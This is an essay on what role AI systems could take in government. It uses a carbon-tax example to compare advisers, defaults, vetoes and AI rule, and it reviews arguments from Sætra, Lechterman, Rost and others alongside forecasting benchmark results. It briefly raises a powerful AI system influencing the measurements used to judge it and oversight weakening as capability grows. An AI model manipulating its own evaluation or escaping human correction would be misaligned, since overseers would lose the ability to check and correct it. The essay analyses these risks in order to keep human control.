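Suppose a country is considering a carbon tax, which makes people pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. Its AI system forecasts that a tax of €80 a tonne would cut emissions by 30 per cent in ten years and cost the average household €200 a year.

| Role of the system | What happens to the €80 tax | What citizens can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The system recommends it and parliament votes | The tax, the rate and the advice |
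| Setter of defaults | It takes effect unless parliament rejects it within 60 days | The tax, if they can organise its rejection in time |
| Holder of a veto | Parliament decides, but the system can block a change in the law | A new tax, but perhaps not an existing one |
| Ruler | The system imposes the tax and adjusts it | Nothing, unless they can remove the system |

An adviser's role is closest to a doctor's. Parliament can reject a recommended tax for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, and voters can vote out a parliament that accepts it.

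A default doesn't remove any options, but it changes what happens when people disagree. Suppose an AI system recommends a tax that the upper house wants and the lower house opposes. If the system only advises, the tax fails because it needs the approval of both houses. If the tax takes effect unless both houses reject it, the same votes make it law. A patient can cross out a ticked box by herself, but a citizen who dislikes a default has to find enough allies to reject it before the deadline.

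A veto's effect depends on the law already in place. While the country has no carbon tax, a system that can only block changes leaves citizens free to go without one. It limits what they can adopt, much as a doctor can decline to offer a treatment that is not clinically indicated. But once the €80 tax exists, the same veto could stop citizens from repealing it, however large their majority.

Under a ruler, citizens could drive less and so pay less, but they could not refuse the tax itself.

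Governments have mostly used AI as an adviser. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that the program could inform a sentence but not determine it, and that judges had to receive warnings about its limitations. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and self-government, mentions a member of the US Congress who finds the chatbot Claude invaluable for outlining legislation, which has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

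In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, went further, at least in name, by making an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. But the decree made Rama responsible for it, so voters still had a person to blame for its decisions.

An AI system that formally only gives advice can have more power than that role suggests. If a judge follows every COMPAS risk score, the program in effect decides the sentence. Governments that use such systems should therefore publish how often officials depart from the advice.

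### The case for AI rule

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People feed in their goals and constraints, and the box returns policies. Rigorous tests show that these policies serve the goals much better than policies from human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how the box reasons.

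Sætra's argument for using something like the box has three premises. The first is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. The second is that governments should carry out the policies that are best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex economic questions. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 satisfied the third premise, but asked what would follow if a later system did.

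Sætra then answers five objections. The first two are that people may need political activity to live well, and that they may not accept a government in which they take no part. He replies that few citizens help to make policy now, and that more might join in if politics dealt only with fundamental values. The third is that computers should not make decisions affecting people's wellbeing, which he says would also rule out automatic brakes in cars. The fourth is that AI may be hard to understand, but he replies that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. The fifth concerns accountability for the system's decisions, which he says could rest with a human council or the system's producers. He also insists on human supervision and a backup in case the system fails.

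These replies show that AI could do much of the work of government, but not that it has the right to rule. The second premise is about which policies a government should carry out, not who has the right to impose them. Anyone who infers that right from the quality of the policies commits what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy. Sætra also has citizens choose only goals. As with values-only voting, those choices would not settle whether the tax should be €40 or €80.

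A more modest argument is that ministers make decisions for other people, so they have a duty to use the best available methods unless they have a strong reason not to. A minister who ignores a provably better forecast seems negligent in the same way as a doctor who ignores a reliable blood test because he prefers his intuition. Defenders of the argument concede that nobody can punish software, but they add that engineers can correct an error in every copy of it, whereas politicians often repeat their mistakes.

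If an AI system gives accurate policy advice, that is a good reason to make ministers consult it and explain in public why they reject its advice, but not proof that they must obey it. A doctor who has read the blood test still needs the patient's permission to treat her. Correcting errors also requires someone outside the system who can recognise them and insist on the correction.

### What would be wrong with a machine that governed well

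Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. If it governed better and engineers had dealt with bias and hacking, people who value democracy only for its results would have to welcome it. They would even have a moral obligation to hand over power to it.

People who value democracy as a form of equality might also struggle to object to rule by an algocrat. A king's power marks his subjects as inferior to him, but an algocrat would not be a member of society or expect privileges. Lechterman thinks the remaining objection may be alienation, because people could no longer see the laws as their own work. He admits that many might accept this in return for much less injustice.

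Lechterman gives up the argument from equality too quickly. Somebody has to maintain the algocrat, update it and decide when to switch it off. Unless citizens have equal control over those people, they are subject to engineers in the asymmetrical way that Estlund describes people being subject to the wise.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) consider AI tools that summarise the views of large numbers of citizens. They would welcome such summaries as an aid to public debate but not as binding decisions. Hardly anyone can check how a language model weighs thousands of statements, whereas everyone can see how "one person, one vote" treats people equally. A model also cannot be held accountable for a decision the way an elected official can.

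People normally give a government authority on conditions, and can withdraw it. Revel and Pénigaud also fear that this would give way to "blind deference" if the adviser seemed vastly superior, "for who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" Medicine suggests that people can refuse advice without being qualified to dispute it. C, the woman who refused dialysis, did not have to be qualified to dispute her consultant's prognosis. If the right to refuse belonged only to people who could out-argue the expert, it would be useless against a very good expert.

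Blind deference is still a danger in practice. A parliament that has accepted fifty good recommendations from an AI may no longer employ anyone who can examine the next one. Rost explains the danger by comparing AI with a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If the bank is secretive, the other checks still work. But if an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, all the checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work.

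Rost applies six tests to an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, and finds that it fails four of them for reasons built into the arrangement. Citizens could not follow its reasons, could not effectively contest its decisions, would find it hard to keep its powers limited, and would depend on a single system that might fail. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two require new political theory. The system's powers could grow even if parliament held a proper vote each time. After several good years with a carbon tax, for example, parliament might let the system regulate transport too, and then farming.

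One can object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, including unelected ones. This shows that the tests distinguish between institutions, but someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject them. The argument also assumes a system that far surpasses people in many fields. A program that only forecasts emissions, and does so in a way economists can check, is more like a central bank's research department.

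The case for democratic control of AI values is also incomplete. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts may choose the values built into AI systems. They argue that a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its user if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. To show that democratic control is needed to prevent wrongful coercion, its advocates must establish that an AI system's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not avoid it in some other way.

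The fourth is especially hard to establish for shopping assistants, because experts could make sure that people had several to choose from, and much easier for a carbon tax. Competition between systems lets a citizen replace an AI adviser she dislikes, but it can't protect her from a ruler, because she cannot live under a different tax without leaving the country. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that democratic procedures rest on values, such as equal votes, that some people reject. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation.

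### How citizens could check the advice

An adviser's accuracy is of little use to people who cannot recognise it, as Viehoff argued about human experts. There is now good public evidence about the accuracy of AI's short-term predictions. ForecastBench is a continuously updated test of probability estimates for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen, and others from databases on subjects such as finance.

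In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is fair. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

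A separate tournament avoids this problem because the humans and bots competed in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

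So AI has roughly caught up with very good human forecasters on questions of this kind. But the market questions on ForecastBench include the current market price, which is a useful clue. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, and neither had the superforecasters' median. A parliament considering a new tax usually has no such price to start from.

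Policy advice is also harder to test than a prediction. If the country adopts the €80 tax, it can measure its emissions ten years later, but it will never observe what they would have been with a tax of €40. A recession or a cheap new battery may have caused part of any fall in emissions. Rost adds that a powerful system could influence the measurements people use to judge it.

An auditor also needs enough tests. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a system that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time takes about 200 independent yes-or-no forecasts from each. Short-term questions can supply these within months, but a country that passes two or three major tax laws a decade would take roughly 700 to 1,000 years to provide 200 tests.

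Auditors can at least discourage guessing. Špecián (2024) notes in *Machine Advisors* that language models sometimes invent academic references or legal precedents without showing any less confidence. One remedy is to ask for probabilities and score them by their squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For events that happen 60 per cent of the time, a system that always gives 60 per cent scores 0.24 on average. One that always gives 90 per cent scores 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50 per cent.

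The government could therefore require the system to publish forecasts of fuel sales and heating bills for the first year of the tax, and let an independent body collect the data and score the forecasts. It could also try the tax in one region first. If the early forecasts were badly wrong, parliament would have good reason to distrust the ten-year forecast. If they were right, parliament would have some reason to trust the ten-year forecast, but not proof that it was correct.

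### Who builds and instructs the adviser

None of these tests would reveal whose values shaped the recommendation. Most of the damage from climate change lies in the future, so the tax rate a system recommends depends on how much weight it gives to future harm. If it discounts harm by 1 per cent a year, €1,000 of damage in fifty years counts as about €610 now. At 4 per cent, it counts as about €140. Two systems with identical forecasts could therefore recommend very different taxes.

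Economists can explain the case for each discount rate, but the choice depends partly on what people owe to later generations. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that no established science determines what a government's AI should optimise. If the AI's builder chooses the discount rate without saying so, citizens may mistake a moral judgment for a technical result.

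Sætra concedes that putting AI in power also puts its makers in power to some extent, and that most of them want to maximise profit. A single official who can edit the system's instructions may be just as dangerous. Parliament should therefore set the main weights by a public vote, and the system should show how changing them would alter its recommendation.

### Helping citizens judge for themselves

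Špecián proposes using language models to improve human decisions without replacing them. Members of an assembly would each consult AI advisers, then debate and vote among themselves. The advisers would be available at any hour, explain technical terms and combine knowledge from several fields. A member who did not understand a carbon forecast could keep asking about it, which is seldom possible at a hearing with a human expert.

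He expects private consultation to make members more independent of their parties and of each other. Debate would catch some of the advisers' errors, and the remaining ones would tend to cancel out in the vote. This works only if the errors are independent, as in Condorcet's theorem, which turns 101 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time into a majority that is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow one model that is right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. Better advice would have made the assembly worse. (Real politicians' errors are far from independent, so the actual loss would be smaller, and there might be a gain.)

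Špecián recommends several models trained on different data. If the members divided about equally among three models, each right 90 per cent of the time and independent of the others, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time. But models that learn from much the same text may make the same mistakes. Adding weaker models does not help. In Wilson's tournament, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points a question, far more than the ten best bots did.

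Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and Špecián's other safeguards may be more useful. He proposes having models argue against each other and write dissenting opinions, and training members to question the models. In a good dissent on the carbon tax, a model would identify which assumption, if false, would make €80 the wrong rate. Members could then debate that assumption without redoing the whole forecast.

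*Building Political Superintelligence* extends this kind of help to ordinary citizens. It proposes AI that informs voters, as well as personal AI agents that follow council meetings, flag decisions affecting their users and suggest how to vote. An agent could tell a farmer what the carbon tax would cost her and when parliament was due to vote on it. She could still ignore its suggestion, and if that were a mistake, it would affect only one vote.

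The essay describes how present AI systems fall short. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but very little from established newspapers. In an experiment on shareholder votes, small changes in the wording of a proposal easily reversed an AI system's recommendation. A lobbyist who learned which wording worked could influence thousands of voters through their own AI advisers.

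Ownership is a harder problem. The essay raises the case of a user who tells her AI agent to file a complaint against the company that runs it. The carbon tax creates a similar conflict, because AI companies use a lot of electricity and would pay more for it. The essay suggests something like a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a lawyer or trustee to act in a client's interests, with technical means of detecting violations. Until such a duty exists, a citizen who asks about the tax should get a second opinion from a system built by a different organisation, preferably one that does not sell AI.
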